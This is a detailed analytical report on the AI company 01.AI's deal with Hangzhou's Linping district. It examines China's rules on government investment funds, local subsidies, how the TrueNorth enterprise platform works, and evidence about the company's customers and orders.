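The ban covers only the reason for setting up a fund, so a fund set up to support local industry can still invest in a company that happens to be moving to the area. Item 17 also encourages governments to drop restrictions on where funds and their managers register, but it does not mention where the companies they invest in have their headquarters. The guideline does not directly forbid a city from buying shares in a company on condition that the company moves there.

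The guideline also requires county-level governments, including city districts such as Linping, to strictly limit new funds. A district with enough money and a good reason may ask a higher level of government for permission to set one up. Existing funds may continue, and the General Office asked governments to keep paying what they had promised.

More detailed rules followed on 12 January 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and three ministries published *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*. These trial rules, valid for five years, govern where government investment funds may put their money. Each province must list its priority industries, and the funds must register in a national system. The funds may not guarantee a company's debts, take on unlimited liability, or disguise loans as share purchases to hide government debt. Such disguised loans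 are a risk when an investor is promised its money back at a fixed return.

Article 8 is the most relevant to the 01.AI deal. It requires local funds and their sub-funds to strictly follow the requirements for a single national market and for proper conduct in attracting companies when they invest in projects. Unlike the 2025 ban, which applies when a government sets up a fund, Article 8 applies each time the fund invests. But it refers to requirements set out elsewhere and does not itself prohibit a headquarters condition. The 2026 rules do not mention reinvestment ratios, so the mild encouragement of 2025 still stands.

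In June 2026 the General Office added an opinion on supervising private investment funds in general. In *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*, 张澳夫 and 张金晶 (2026) of the rating agency Dagong present it as part of the same tightening, aimed at making fund managers take responsibility for risk.

Local governments have changed their language more clearly than their aims. Shangcheng's 2023 fund had a section called an "investment attraction fund", according to the district's note on its 2025 draft. The draft drops the name, but the investment promotion bureau still comments on each proposal, and the district still assesses its funds partly on local development. Funds that invest mainly in Shangcheng-registered companies in favoured industries may also run for longer.

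Xiamen, a port city in Fujian, uses a softer incentive instead of a fixed ratio. Under its *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025), the city compares the investment firms it works with, partly by how many projects they bring to Xiamen, and uses the results to decide which firms get more money. A manager who wants more money therefore has much the same reason to invest locally as under a formal requirement.

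### Why the unnamed investor matters

Both sets of central rules define a government investment fund by its budget money. Chongqing makes the resulting division explicit in its *重庆市国有投资基金管理暂行办法* (2026), which separates government investment funds from funds that state-owned companies pay for. Chongqing's rules do not bind Hangzhou, but they follow the same central guideline. Three kinds of investor are possible for 01.AI:

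| Who buys the shares | Do the central fund rules apply? | What this would mean for 01.AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fund with money from the city or district budget | Yes | The fund may not exist to attract companies, and it must follow the 2026 rules when it invests |
| A state-owned company or its fund, using budget money earmarked for a fund | In principle, yes | Much the same limits apply |
| A state-owned company or its fund, using the company's own money | Not under the definition | Other rules on state assets apply, but not the ban in item 17 |

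The city and district may also have used different kinds of investor, so the fund rules could apply to only one half of the money. Even if all of it came from government investment funds, the known facts would not show that Hangzhou broke the rules. An older fund with a broad industrial purpose would probably be allowed to buy into 01.AI. A fund that Linping created this year just to attract the company would be much harder to defend, and would also have needed approval from a higher level of government.

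The planned joint fund may be more likely than the stake itself to conflict with the rules. If it takes budget money and its main purpose is to bring companies to Linping, as local reports suggest, it will closely resemble the kind of fund the General Office banned. Linping could avoid this by using a state-owned company's own capital, or by giving the fund a wider purpose and letting it invest outside the district.

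## What Linping offers and what it expects in return

Linping has many factories but no famous AI company. It has 30 listed companies, and its larger industrial firms produce goods worth more than 180 billion yuan (about $27 billion) a year, according to 杭州网. Those industrial firms' value added (output minus the cost of materials and other inputs) grew 7.2% in the first half of 2026, the fastest first-half growth in about five years.

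Linping and its neighbour Yuhang were a single district until 2021, when the city split it and Alibaba's main campus ended up in Yuhang. According to a 杭州网 article, Yuhang is now the main centre for AI and the digital economy, Binjiang tests general-purpose AI and robots before mass production, and Xiaoshan concentrates on machine vision and manufacturing. The article leaves out Gongshu, the central district where DeepSeek started. The provincial plan assigns Linping computing chips, new types of computing, AI applications and a "valley" for intelligent robots. Linping therefore hopes to be the place where businesses use the models that companies elsewhere in the city develop.

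The local press often quotes a growth rate of 48.3% for Linping's AI industry in the first half of 2026, but does not give the output in yuan. The industry appears to be small. The larger companies in the district's "Computing Power Town" had revenue of 4.73 billion yuan in those six months, Hangzhou Daily reported. That is about 2% of the revenue of Hangzhou's AI industry, and some of it is unrelated to AI.

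At a meeting early in 2026, Linping's Party leadership said the district had "some base" in AI but no advantage of scale, and would have to specialise. The remark appears in 胡, 陆 and 张佩 (2026), *临平数智城：38平方公里的创新“密度”*, a promotional page in Zhejiang Daily.

Clothing is one of Linping's specialities. Its "fashion town", next to the computing town, has more than 6,300 companies, and some already use AI. Jiayi Garments (嘉溢制衣) cut its delivery time from over ten weeks to under four after it brought in a large model and other digital systems, according to the Zhejiang Daily page. A local software company, Dianjia (店家科技), sells AI agents that decide how much stock each shop should get. An employee who used to handle 20 or 30 shops a day can now handle several hundred in minutes. These are the suppliers' and the district's own figures, but they show that local demand exists and that 01.AI will have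 competitors in supply-chain work, one of the three fields its announcement lists.

### Access to factories

Chinese officials use the word "scenario" (场景) for a real setting where a company can try out a new technology. *中国创新场景应用促进民营经济健康发展* (宋 and 马, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes scenarios as a bridge between research and the market. A supplier of factory software needs real orders, machine records and staff to find out where its product fails, because a demonstration in an office can reveal little. It then needs a customer willing to vouch for the product.

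The factory takes most of the risk in such a trial, because it shares sensitive data, commits staff time and may have to interrupt production. To address this, Linping offers a "scenario innovation voucher", which 杭州网 reports subsidises both the large company that opens its site and the company that uses the site. The article does not give the amount or the conditions.

City money may be available too. In February 2026 GMT8 Press reported that Hangzhou would support joint projects between AI companies and the businesses that try their products with up to 5 million yuan each. The city's older AI measures (杭州市人民政府办公厅, 2024, *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施*) also offer awards of up to 5 million yuan for AI solutions that a manufacturer has put to use for the first time. The city picks at most five a year.

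For 01.AI this help may be worth more than any computing subsidy, since a subsidised trial is easier to sell. But many other places offer the same help. The central government issued a national policy on scenarios in November 2025, and Zhejiang province followed with a plan to open at least 150 new scenarios a year from 2026 (*浙江省加快新场景建设应用 推动科技和产业高质量发展行动方案*).

*把整座城市变成新技术“试验场”！* (周, 2026), in Wenzhou Daily, reports that Wenzhou, another manufacturing city in Zhejiang, promises at least 100 a year of its own. Its scheme covers more than local media describe in Linping. Wenzhou will compensate first buyers for some of their losses, offer special insurance and excuse officials for honest mistakes. In October, a Wenzhou company had a new type of transformer working at a fast-charging station for buses 13 days after it left the production line.

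Linping can offer 01.AI access to many manufacturers located close together. No source shows how many of them have agreed to give it that access.

### Money for computing and research

Linping's other support mostly lowers the cost of computing, through compute vouchers that subsidize part of a company's bill for AI computing. Zhejiang Daily described the fund, vouchers and research grants in July 2026, more than three months before the signing, so Linping did not create them for 01.AI.

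| Support | Who pays | Who qualifies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing industry fund | Set up by Linping; contributors not named | Not published | 400 million yuan for the whole fund |
| Compute vouchers | Linping; any city share not stated | Companies that buy AI computing | 2 million yuan per company per year |
| Research grants | Linping | Companies that develop large models | 3 million yuan |
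| Scenario vouchers | Linping | Companies that open a site and companies that use it | Not published |
| Pooled buying | The buyers themselves | Mainly small and medium-sized companies | None published |

The fund is the only part of Linping's offer that invests. A company that takes its money gives something in return, normally shares, whereas a company that receives a voucher or a grant owes nothing if it meets the conditions.

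The published accounts do not include the share of a computing bill that Linping's vouchers cover. Hangzhou's city vouchers cover up to 30%, with a limit of 8 million yuan a year for most companies. They have a total budget of 250 million yuan, the city and its districts share the cost, and the measures run until the end of 2027. If Linping also covered 30%, a company would reach the district's limit with a computing bill of about 6.7 million yuan.

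It is unclear whether a company can claim from both the city and the district. The 2024 measures say that where their policies overlap, a company gets only the more generous support. But a year later, China Daily reported that Hangzhou was offering combined subsidies of up to 60%. The same report puts the voucher programme at 10 billion yuan over four years, which is probably a translation error, since 250 million yuan a year would come to 1 billion.

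The Hangzhou Data Elements Operations Center, in the computing town, pools orders from companies too small to bargain alone and negotiates one price with the suppliers, according to *Linping leverages computing power to drive digital intelligence breakthroughs* (2025) on the city's English website. In the first half of 2026 the center handled more than 60 million yuan of orders from just over 30 companies, or roughly 2 million yuan each. Local media say the center can cut a company's costs by up to half.

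The center can draw on more than 6,000 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). That is about a tenth of the capacity the city reported in *Hangzhou's AI computing power ranks 2nd in China* (2026), if both figures measure the same kind of calculation.

### Jiyi AI as a recipient

Jiyi AI, the game company that worked with 01.AI before the agreement, is the local media's main example of a company that has benefited. Its SoonPlay platform generates the framework of a game from just 20 seconds of reference video. Training the platform's models takes a lot of computing, and compute vouchers saved Jiyi about half of that cost, according to 杭州网. The company has since raised nearly 100 million yuan and planned to start selling the platform more widely in the second half of 2026.

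A saving of half is more than the city's vouchers alone would provide. Jiyi may have combined city and district support, or the article may have also counted the discount from pooled buying. The example is better evidence of Linping's appeal to companies that train models than of its appeal to 01.AI.

No source reports that 01.AI has received, applied for or been promised any of this support, though local articles can easily suggest otherwise by describing the subsidies alongside news of the company's arrival. 01.AI could probably claim some of them, such as the city's vouchers for companies that build AI agents on registered models. The research grant fits less well because Linping offers it for developing large models, and 01.AI now adapts other developers' models. Fine-tuning might count, depending on how the district interprets its rules.

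The subsidies are unlikely to be why Lee chose Linping. Even a full voucher and a full research grant would total only 5 million yuan, which is at most 2.5% of the investment if "several hundred million yuan" means at least 200 million. 01.AI also usually installs its software on customers' own servers, so the customers bear much of the computing cost.

### The planned joint fund

Linping expects 01.AI to bring other companies with it. 杭州网 describes 01.AI's model as the future "brain" of a local industry and links it to an industrial park that Linping is building for robot components. This is a strange match because 01.AI's products help managers with sales, investment and other business decisions, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the company makes software to control robots.

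The joint fund is the most concrete part of this plan. According to both local reports, Linping and 01.AI would set it up together, which implies that both would put in money. Neither report gives their shares or names a manager. The district wants the fund to invest in Linping companies to keep the money and the new businesses nearby. 01.AI would get small stakes in companies that might become its partners or customers.

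If the fund invested in a start-up that then bought 01.AI's software, some of 01.AI's revenue would come indirectly from its own fund. That could cause a problem before a stock market listing, when auditors would want to know about such sales. There is no evidence that the parties plan any.

Zhipu's new 1 billion yuan fund in Shangcheng is the best available model. State-backed investors hold 60% of it, and the other 40% belongs to four partners, including affiliates of Zhipu and of QuantGroup, a listed company that sells AI for e-commerce and robots. According to QuantGroup's announcement, Hangzhou Jizhi, a company separate from Zhipu, runs the fund as managing partner. Its representative is Du Feng, a founding partner of Jiangmen Ventures, a venture firm that invested early in Zhipu.

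If Linping copied this arrangement, public money would supply most of the fund, a professional investor would choose the companies, and 01.AI would contribute its name and a modest sum. This would be sensible, since 01.AI is not known to have much experience running a fund, though Lee has plenty from Sinovation Ventures. Sinovation would be an obvious candidate to manage the fund, but that would raise the question of whether Lee was earning fees from the same governments that had just invested in 01.AI.

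Such a partnership does little to tie an AI company to one place. In May 2026, four months before the Zhipu fund in Hangzhou, a Zhipu subsidiary set up a 540 million yuan AI fund in Shanghai with a state-backed securities group. 01.AI already has bases in Neijiang and Wuhan, so Linping can't count on being its only local partner either.

### What Hangzhou wants

The city government says it wants Hangzhou to become China's leading city for AI. The city's AI industry had revenue of 211.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 23.4% from a year earlier, according to *Hangzhou's AI industry gains momentum* (2026) on the city's website. Tang, reporting for the news site ECNS, puts the "core" AI industry's revenue for all of 2025 at 460 billion yuan, well above the city's target of 390 billion. The two figures may not cover the same businesses, because if they did, revenue in the second half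 of 2025 would have been almost 70% higher than in the first.

Hangzhou's further targets for 2026 include more computing capacity and over ten showcase projects in which established industries use AI. 01.AI's base would suit the second target, but it fits less well with how the city advertises itself to investors. In *Meet Hangzhou's New Eight Steeds that will define the next decade* (2026), the Hangzhou Investment Promotion Bureau praises a shift from "soft applications" towards chips, robots, satellites and other hardware, and says local state-owned funds are "heavily supporting" the scene. 01.AI sells software, so the city is evidently less committed to hardware than its advertising implies.

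Lee told 杭州网 that Hangzhou's bigger opportunity in AI was still to come, and his hopes for industrial AI there rest on the city's private companies. He had just accepted the city's money, so praise was to be expected, but his argument is reasonable. Private manufacturers can decide quickly to try new software, and Zhejiang has a great many of them. But their owners watch costs closely and may be reluctant to pay for long consulting projects once the subsidised trial ends.

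### Competition between cities

One objection to deals like this is that cities spend public money bidding for the same companies. Compute vouchers show how similar the bids have become. The table draws on the city measures and four other sources: 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】杭州蕭山發布OpenClaw支持措施，算力補貼最高2000萬元*, 嘉兴市人民政府办公室's *嘉兴市支持人工智能OPC创新发展的若干措施（试行）* (2026), 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* and 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025).

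| Place | Share of the computing bill | Most a company can get in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Linping | Not published | 2 million yuan |
| Hangzhou, city scheme | Up to 30% | 8 million yuan, more for some model developers |
| Xiaoshan district, Hangzhou (draft) | 50%, for certain companies developing AI agents | 20 million yuan |
| Jiaxing, a neighbouring city | Not stated | 2 million yuan |
| Beijing's economic development zone | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan |
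| Shanghai | Up to 30%, or up to 100% for one year for some early-stage companies | Not stated |

When Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou all pay 30%, the subsidies give companies little reason to choose one city over another, and taxpayers in all three bear the cost. Some of the money may still do good by letting young companies experiment more, but that would be true wherever they were based.

Linping's main offer to 01.AI was to buy shares in the company and introduce it to local manufacturers. Its subsidies were clearly not the largest available. Shanghai's "model vouchers", for example, seem well suited to 01.AI's customers. They repay up to half of a contract, to a limit of 5 million yuan, when a business installs another developer's model on its own systems for a specialised use. Whether Linping overpaid depends on the price of the shares, which nobody has disclosed.

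Hangzhou's supporters reply that founders come for the working conditions. Jason King, who runs a medical AI company there, told CNA's *From robot dogs to AI doctors* that officials tell him when a subsidy is available and that the money arrives almost at once. The head of a local entrepreneurs' association pointed out that none of the founders of the "Six Little Dragons", Hangzhou's best-known technology start-ups, was born in the city. This is good evidence that Hangzhou attracts founders, but it is weaker evidence about 01.AI, because those founders built their companies in Hangzhou, while 01.AI has spent more than three years in Beijing.

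The other objection is that a company can move its headquarters on paper while its staff stay where they are. 01.AI could do this easily. In July Lee said that around half of its business came from outside mainland China, according to 聯合新聞網's *李開復旗下零一萬物啟動上市前融資 力拚2027年赴港IPO*. Customers in Europe or South America have no reason to care whether a sales team is in Beijing or Linping.

Jobs at the headquarters cannot be the main benefit to Linping, because even if all of 01.AI's roughly 240 employees moved, they would be a small addition to a computing town with more than 2,800 companies. A registered address alone would give Linping some tax revenue and a famous name to show other companies, but it would do little for the factories, which need engineers who can spend weeks on site.

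A government can guard against a company moving only on paper. The Beijing zone pays its compute vouchers only to organisations that have fixed premises and operate within its boundaries. Linping could attach a similar condition to its investment.

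## How 01.AI's product is put to work in a company

A manufacturer that joins a project at the Linping base will get a software platform called TrueNorth and engineers to adapt it to the business. 01.AI also offers strategy advice to the customer's top managers, according to its home page, *Make AI Work*.

Linping's strengths are machining and precision manufacturing, according to 杭州网. The district has six national "single-product champions", companies that lead the market for one narrow product. Its larger industrial firms spent 4.68% of their revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026. Firms like these are plausible first customers because they already pay for new technology.

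01.AI's base in Neijiang, a city in Sichuan province, shows that a base can also be used to attract businesses. It opened on 25 November 2026 with seven AI projects signed, according to 财经网's *零一万物携手四川内江启用数智产业基地，推动区域产业AI转型* (2026). The article describes the projects as settling in the city, the usual wording for businesses that a local government has attracted. A base could fill with new AI companies while older factories nearby go on working as before, so the number of projects signed in Linping will be a poor measure of what local manufacturers gain.

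### How TrueNorth works

01.AI released TrueNorth in July 2026. It is almost certainly the same product as Wance AI, since the Chinese and English descriptions both call it an "enterprise AI decision hub" and list the same three applications. The product page, *TrueNorth Enterprise AI Decision Hub*, explains the management problems the platform addresses but gives little technical detail. The company's *AI Native* page, which promotes Lee's book of that name, is more specific and lists a model as the "brain", an ontology as the map of the business, real-time context as the "GPS", and an operating system that carries out the work.

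All of these need the customer's data. A manufacturer may keep its accounts in one system, its machine records in another and much of the rest in spreadsheets. 01.AI's engineers connect these sources so that the platform can search them together. This work probably takes up much of a first project, because two systems may use different names for the same part or record the same sale in different months.

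The engineers then build the ontology, a structured map of the company that software can query. It covers the company's products, customers, processes and people, and how they relate. For a machinery maker, it would link each customer to its orders, each order to a machine, and each machine to its parts and suppliers. It can also record which actions the software may take and who has to approve them. Lee's examples of what it contains include who reports to whom and who has the final say on which decision. In the Huxiu interview *对话李开复：不再追逐OpenAI，零一万物转身瞄准Palantir* (宋思杭, 2026), he said that such knowledge used to exist only in people's heads, in meetings and in Excel files.

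An ontology changes slowly, while stock levels and delivery dates can change by the hour. TrueNorth therefore adds current context, such as today's orders or a late shipment, before the model answers.

Several agents then each work on part of the question. They run on an open-weight model that 01.AI has adapted. Lee compares a model without the other layers to a brilliant new graduate who knows nothing about the company. He thinks this is why many businesses that installed DeepSeek's model in 2025 found that nobody used it. According to 01.AI's *Company Overview*, its older platform, WorldWise, already had tools for fine-tuning models and running several agents, so TrueNorth probably builds on it.

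The last layer tracks what managers decided, who is responsible and what happened next. 01.AI calls this a "closed loop" and says the records help improve the system over time.

### The comparison with Palantir

Lee calls 01.AI "the Palantir of China". Palantir, an American company, first supplied data software to intelligence agencies and the military, and later to businesses. It made the ontology central to its products long before today's language models existed.

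Palantir's best-known industrial customer is Airbus, which in 2015 wanted to speed up production of its A350 airliner. 二毛 (2026) describes how Palantir combined data on production plans, work teams, parts deliveries and defects in *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？*, a critical essay republished by Huxiu. According to the essay, the work involved five million parts and factories in four countries, and A350 deliveries sped up by 33%. This second-hand account does not separate the software's effect from that of any other changes Airbus made.

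01.AI has copied the method but has competitors in China. In March 2026 the AI company 创新奇智 (AInnovation) launched its own platform of ontologies and agents for factories, which maps equipment, materials, production processes and staff. 环球网's *创新奇智正式发布AInnoGC 工业本体智能体平台* also cites the research firm IDC, which found that the share of Chinese industrial companies using large models or agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Linping's manufacturers therefore probably have other suppliers to choose from.

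### The applications

Customers use TrueNorth through three applications. Boss AI, the main one, is for chief executives. It diagnoses problems in operations, flags risks and checks whether staff have carried out decisions. TopSales AI helps sales teams judge which leads are worth pursuing, match products to customers and decide where to send their technical specialists. Investor AI assesses possible investments and acquisitions, including their risks and likely returns.

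Lee uses a version of Boss AI at 01.AI. He said it reads meeting records, identifies key employees, flags which of them may resign and helps him test strategies. This could be very useful to a chief executive, because managers often soften bad news as they pass it up. But employees who know that software is reading their meetings may start to choose their words carefully or talk elsewhere, which would make the data worse.

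The company's strongest claim for these products is that its own sales improved after it started using them. Yao Can, its head of product, said orders grew about fivefold and the conversion of sales leads about twofold, according to 格隆汇's *李开复：不止于“中国版Palantir”，零一万物想重新定义企业AI服务的边界* (2026). Lee explained the growth differently. When 宋思杭 asked what had changed most, he said 01.AI had found ways to win large contracts in China and abroad, and named its local-government projects in Wuhan and Neijiang. The software may have helped the sales team, but there is no way to tell how much.

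### Why the software runs on the customer's servers

Customers can keep sensitive data on their own servers because the models 01.AI adapts are open-weight. 01.AI also sells an "appliance", a server with a model and software already installed.

Lee admits that this makes costs more complicated, according to 聯合新聞網, but says many businesses choose it anyway. The customer has to pay for computing equipment that may sit idle at night, and someone has to install updates at every site. The arrangement also limits what 01.AI can learn from its customers. A cloud company can see how thousands of clients use its product, but 01.AI's engineers can take back only the information each customer allows.

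### A hypothetical question from a Linping factory

The company, agents and figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow 01.AI's description of its platform. The head of a Linping machinery maker asks Boss AI why margins fell last quarter. Sales were unchanged from the previous quarter at 100 million yuan, but the gross margin (the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods) fell from 25% to 21%, so gross profit fell by 4 million yuan.

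| Step | What happens | How an error could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Engineers have connected the accounts, order book, steel purchases, timesheets and machine logs | A sale appears in the wrong quarter |
| Ontology | The platform links each sale to a machine, its parts and their costs | Engineers have filed a custom machine as a standard one |
| Context | The platform adds current prices and recent delays | A price list is out of date |
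| Finance agent | Separates the effect of what the company sold from the effect of higher costs | It treats a one-off cost as permanent |
| Purchasing agent | Estimates the effect of steel prices | It applies the new price to steel bought earlier |
| Production agent | Looks for overtime, stoppages and spoiled parts | Workers did not record the spoiled parts |
| Decision | The head of the company chooses what to change | A neat explanation discourages further checks |
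| Tracking | The platform follows the decision and the next quarter's margin | The margin recovers for an unrelated reason |

The finance agent finds that custom machines, which earn a 30% margin, fell from half of sales to 30%. Standard machines earn only 20%, so this shift alone lowers the overall margin to 23% and accounts for 2 million yuan. The purchasing agent multiplies the 3,000 tonnes of steel used by a price rise of 500 yuan a tonne and gets 1.5 million. The production agent finds 500,000 yuan of extra overtime. The three amounts add up to exactly 4 million, so the head of the company decides to raise prices and push sales of custom machines.

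But the factory had bought 2,000 of the 3,000 tonnes of steel before the price rose, so the increase cost it only 500,000 yuan. It lost the other million on parts that a badly adjusted machine had spoiled, which nobody had logged. Every agent calculated correctly and the total matched the accounts, but the faulty machine is still running. A stocktake or a walk around the workshop would have caught the mistake.

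### Engineers on site

A forward-deployed engineer works inside the customer's business to fit the software to it. 01.AI also borrowed this role from Palantir. Its engineers break a problem into smaller tasks, connect the data, build a prototype and test it with the people who will use it. Much of the skill is in noticing rules that employees follow but have never written down.

Lee told 宋思杭 that 01.AI charges less than the consulting firm McKinsey and does more. A consulting firm delivers only a plan, he said, while 01.AI's staff also build the systems, help set up the customer's own team and change working processes on site. The business can therefore grow only as fast as it finds engineers. In July, Lee said the bottleneck was a shortage of people who could speak English, Arabic or other languages and fly out to customers, not a lack of demand, 格隆汇 reported. The company has since announced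 a scheme to train such engineers with the staffing company FESCO and other partners, according to its *News* page.

01.AI has about 240 employees. Even if most of them were engineers, it could send teams of five to at most a few dozen customers at once, so its overseas projects and the Linping base may compete for the same engineers.

### Why Lee wants the chief executive in charge

Lee insists that the customer's chief executive lead the project personally. The *AI Native* page adds that the chief executive should appoint a chief AI officer who reports directly to them, and should judge the work by measures such as revenue, margin and cash flow. Lee argues that a department can buy its own tools, but only the chief executive can change how departments work together. He says projects started at lower levels often end as demonstrations that have no effect on the company's financial results.

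He also has a commercial reason for the rule. He says a single agent sells for a few hundred thousand yuan, while a project led by the chief executive is worth ten million or more. 二毛 accuses him of selling anxiety, and quotes him telling business leaders that they will either crush their competitors with AI or be crushed themselves. Even so, the rule makes sense for a question like the one about margins, which needs data from finance, purchasing and production. But employees may hesitate to report that the chief executive's favourite project isn't working.

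### What McKinsey's survey found

金融界 uses McKinsey's 2026 survey to explain why businesses need this kind of help. It reports that 80% of companies say AI has raised their employees' productivity, but only 6% say its effect on EBIT (earnings before interest and tax, roughly operating profit) is above 5%.

The survey itself reports people's answers, which is not quite the same thing. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is based on responses from 1,719 people in May and June. The 80% are individuals who use AI at work and say it has made them more productive. The 6% are respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's EBIT and also call its value "significant". The share crediting AI with that much EBIT, whether or not they call its value significant, could be higher. 金融界 omits the 37% who see at least some positive effect on EBIT, a share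 about the same as a year earlier.

The commentary is still right that personal gains are much more common than large gains in profit. The respondents came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world output. But the answers are employees' and managers' estimates, and nobody checked them against company accounts.

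Some of the findings support 01.AI's method. The 6%, whom McKinsey calls "high performers", were twice as likely as the others to say their senior leaders were committed to AI. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also more likely to have a "semantic layer" or "knowledge graph", which organises data into objects and links much as an ontology does. These are only correlations among 92 high performers, and successful companies may have more money and attention to spare for AI. McKinsey also sells advice on such projects.

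Other results are less encouraging for Linping. The share of organisations using agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Most of Linping's manufacturers must be in the smaller group, since the district's larger industrial firms together produce only about $27 billion a year. Only 3% of all respondents had got beyond pilots with agents in manufacturing, the lowest share for any function, although many respondents work for businesses without factories.

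### The egg farms

01.AI's egg-farming project is the one most like a Linping factory. On 2 June 2026, 01.AI and Charoen Pokphand, a Thai conglomerate with large farming and food businesses, launched a joint venture for it called Wanfeng Intelligence (万蜂智能). The venture will start with egg farms in China and may later expand to Charoen Pokphand's markets in Southeast Asia. The fullest account is 实况网's *把百年农业经验交给 AI，正大集团和零一万物要让AI走进农业一线* (2026), which is promotional but has useful detail.

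01.AI's engineers spent days eating and living with the farm workers. They found plenty of data on accounts and flock health, and a lot of know-how that only experienced workers had. A central measure is the feed-to-egg ratio, the amount of feed needed to produce a given amount of eggs. A good manager can keep the ratio low in one hen house but can't watch a hundred.

The planned system would combine readings from sensors and cameras in the hen houses with business data. Agents would interpret the data, and machines would then carry out inspections or isolate sick birds. A final layer would use the results to improve the system. A mistake could directly harm the flock because the system would act on its data, whereas Boss AI advises a manager.

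Under "Key Outcomes", the *AI Native* page lists a rise in automation from 20% to 40% and a 5% reduction in deaths and culling (the removal of sick or unproductive birds). It is unclear whether the venture has measured these results or is aiming for them, but they look more like targets, given how new the venture is. The page gives no start date, number of farms or comparison group, and only 01.AI has published the figures.

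Charoen Pokphand is also working with other AI suppliers. Four days before the launch of Wanfeng, VnEconomy (2026) reported that Charoen Pokphand's food company had signed a preliminary agreement with the Vietnamese technology group FPT to use AI in its business in Vietnam. Success on Chinese farms therefore may not bring 01.AI Charoen Pokphand's business elsewhere.

### The work in Kazakhstan

01.AI's best-known foreign customer is the government of Kazakhstan, which wants "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. Together they developed AlemLLM, a Kazakh-language model, and in June 2026 they set up a joint venture called Q.AI, run by Dmitriy Mun, a former vice minister for AI. Lee sits on an AI council chaired by Kazakhstan's president, and 01.AI has signed a memorandum with the energy ministry.

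The partners have also begun a trial of an AI education platform in ten rural schools and plan to extend it to 500 in 2027, according to 金融界. The company's material includes no test scores or other results, so while the planned expansion is evidence of political support, it doesn't show that the platform improves teaching.

01.AI's work in Kazakhstan shows that it can win and keep a government's trust, but is weak evidence about TrueNorth, because the language model and school platform there have little in common with a system that explains a factory's costs. 金融界 also lists large manufacturers, a leading Chinese investment firm, an international energy company and a multinational insurer as customers, but doesn't name them or report any results.

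### Whether one project makes the next one cheaper

01.AI's plan depends on reusing work from earlier projects. 格隆汇 says that each project the company completes teaches it more about the industry, so the next one is faster to deliver and costs less. If this is true, 01.AI can grow like a software company. Otherwise, each new customer will need about as many engineers as the last, as in consulting.

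Lee gives two reasons to believe it. First, AI has made custom work much cheaper, so turning a demonstration into a usable product may take anywhere from a day to a couple of months. Second, chief executives in different industries share many problems, such as losing good staff or failing to carry out a strategy, so 01.AI can sell them much the same application.

Some parts of a project should carry over, including the agents, the screens and the connections to common accounting systems. The ontology is harder to reuse because every company has its own products, processes and exceptions. In 01.AI's farm project, 实况网 reported, a veteran's way of managing the feed-to-egg ratio on one farm may not work on another because the farms differ so much. Machinery makers with different owners will probably vary more than egg farms within one group.

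Linping may be a good place to try this because it has many manufacturers in related trades, so 01.AI could base a second machinery maker's ontology on the first one's. But some of these manufacturers compete, and a customer may not want 01.AI to use what it learned from them to help a nearby rival.

Cheaper custom software also helps 01.AI's competitors and customers. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

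The claim is plausible for the software but unproven for the business as a whole. 01.AI's public material doesn't include the figures needed to test it, which are how many engineer-days the first, fifth and tenth similar projects took and whether profit margins rose across them. Even 金融界 says the company's long-term value depends on using one successful project to make the next more efficient.

### Custom work and dependence on Lee

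Critics doubt that 01.AI can get that far. 二毛 compares it to a consulting firm whose clients are buying one star partner's reputation and may leave when he does. Lee is 65 and describes himself as the company's biggest salesman. Over the past year he met about a hundred chief executives one to one, half of them outside China, and he once saw 30 in two days in Switzerland. His rule about chief executives makes the company more dependent on him, because few others at 01.AI can get meetings with them so easily.

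The essay also argues that 01.AI is repeating the mistakes of an earlier generation of Chinese AI companies. Those companies won large customers with good technology, then got stuck in long projects full of custom work, inspections and late payments. SenseTime, the best known of them, lost 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of less than 3.8 billion. In 2025 customers still owed it more than 3.3 billion yuan on bills over three years old. SenseTime's unpaid bills are a better comparison than its losses, because 01.AI also does custom work for large customers but no longer pays to train large models of its own.

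Lee accepts part of the criticism. In August he said that services for businesses could not grow as explosively as consumer products or the sale of model access, but business customers were more loyal, 聯合新聞網 reported. He also says 01.AI delivers a platform on which customers can keep building agents, so the work does not end with one project.

The most useful evidence about Lee's own role is the share of meetings that lead to sales, which he put at 10% to 15%. He said that management software sold more easily than pure consulting because customers could see its value sooner, which gives some support to the idea that the product can eventually sell on its own merits. 01.AI also has a vice president of sales, Sandy Shen, who used to manage sales for Baidu in 15 provinces and cities. Repeat purchases by customers Lee never met would answer the critics.

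## 01.AI's orders, revenue and local-government customers

Hangzhou and Linping are investing in a small, fast-growing company. In 2025, 01.AI signed orders worth about 500 million yuan and had audited revenue of 250 million yuan, roughly two and a half times the 2024 revenue figure that Lee gave LatePost. Order value is the total value of contracts signed, while revenue is income from work delivered that year.

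Both 2025 figures come from 虎嗅网's introduction to Lee's May 2026 anniversary speech. 二毛 attributes them to Lee, but neither appears in the printed speech. 01.AI had not yet published its first annual results, so outsiders couldn't see the accounts described as "audited".

### Whether 01.AI had signed 1.5 billion yuan by May

Reports disagree about 01.AI's most quoted order figure for 2026. In the speech, Lee told employees that the company must win contracts worth 1.5 to 2 billion yuan this year, but according to the introduction to the same article, orders had already passed 1.5 billion.

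| Date in 2026 | Source | What it reports about the 1.5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Lee's speech, printed by 虎嗅网 | The bottom of this year's target range |
| 28 May | The introduction to the speech | Passed by May |
| 1 June | The critical essay on 虎嗅网 | Passed by May |
| 24 June | 宋思杭's interview with Lee | Already reached, and also this year's target |
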